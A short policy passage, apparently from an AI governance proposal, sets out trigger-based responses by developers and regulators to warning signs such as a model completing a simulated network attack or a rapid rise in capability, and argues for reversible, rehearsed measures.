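- If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network in even one of ten attempts, the developer restricts staff access, and the regulator tells power companies and hospitals which kinds of flaw to fix first.
- If a developer's capability index rises at twice its earlier pace for three months, examiners check how it uses its computing power, and it gives its agents no further autonomy until they have finished.
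- If a report does not arrive, the regulator assumes the worst plausible figure and acts on that.

All of these are easy to reverse, which matters because some alarms will be false. Stopping a training run or blocking a release is more disruptive, so the agreement should specify who decides, on what evidence and by when, without making the result automatic. Officials should be free to depart from the plan if they publish their reasons. They should also practice it. A single exercise could show whether a regulator can reach someone at a developer in the middle of a weekend night.
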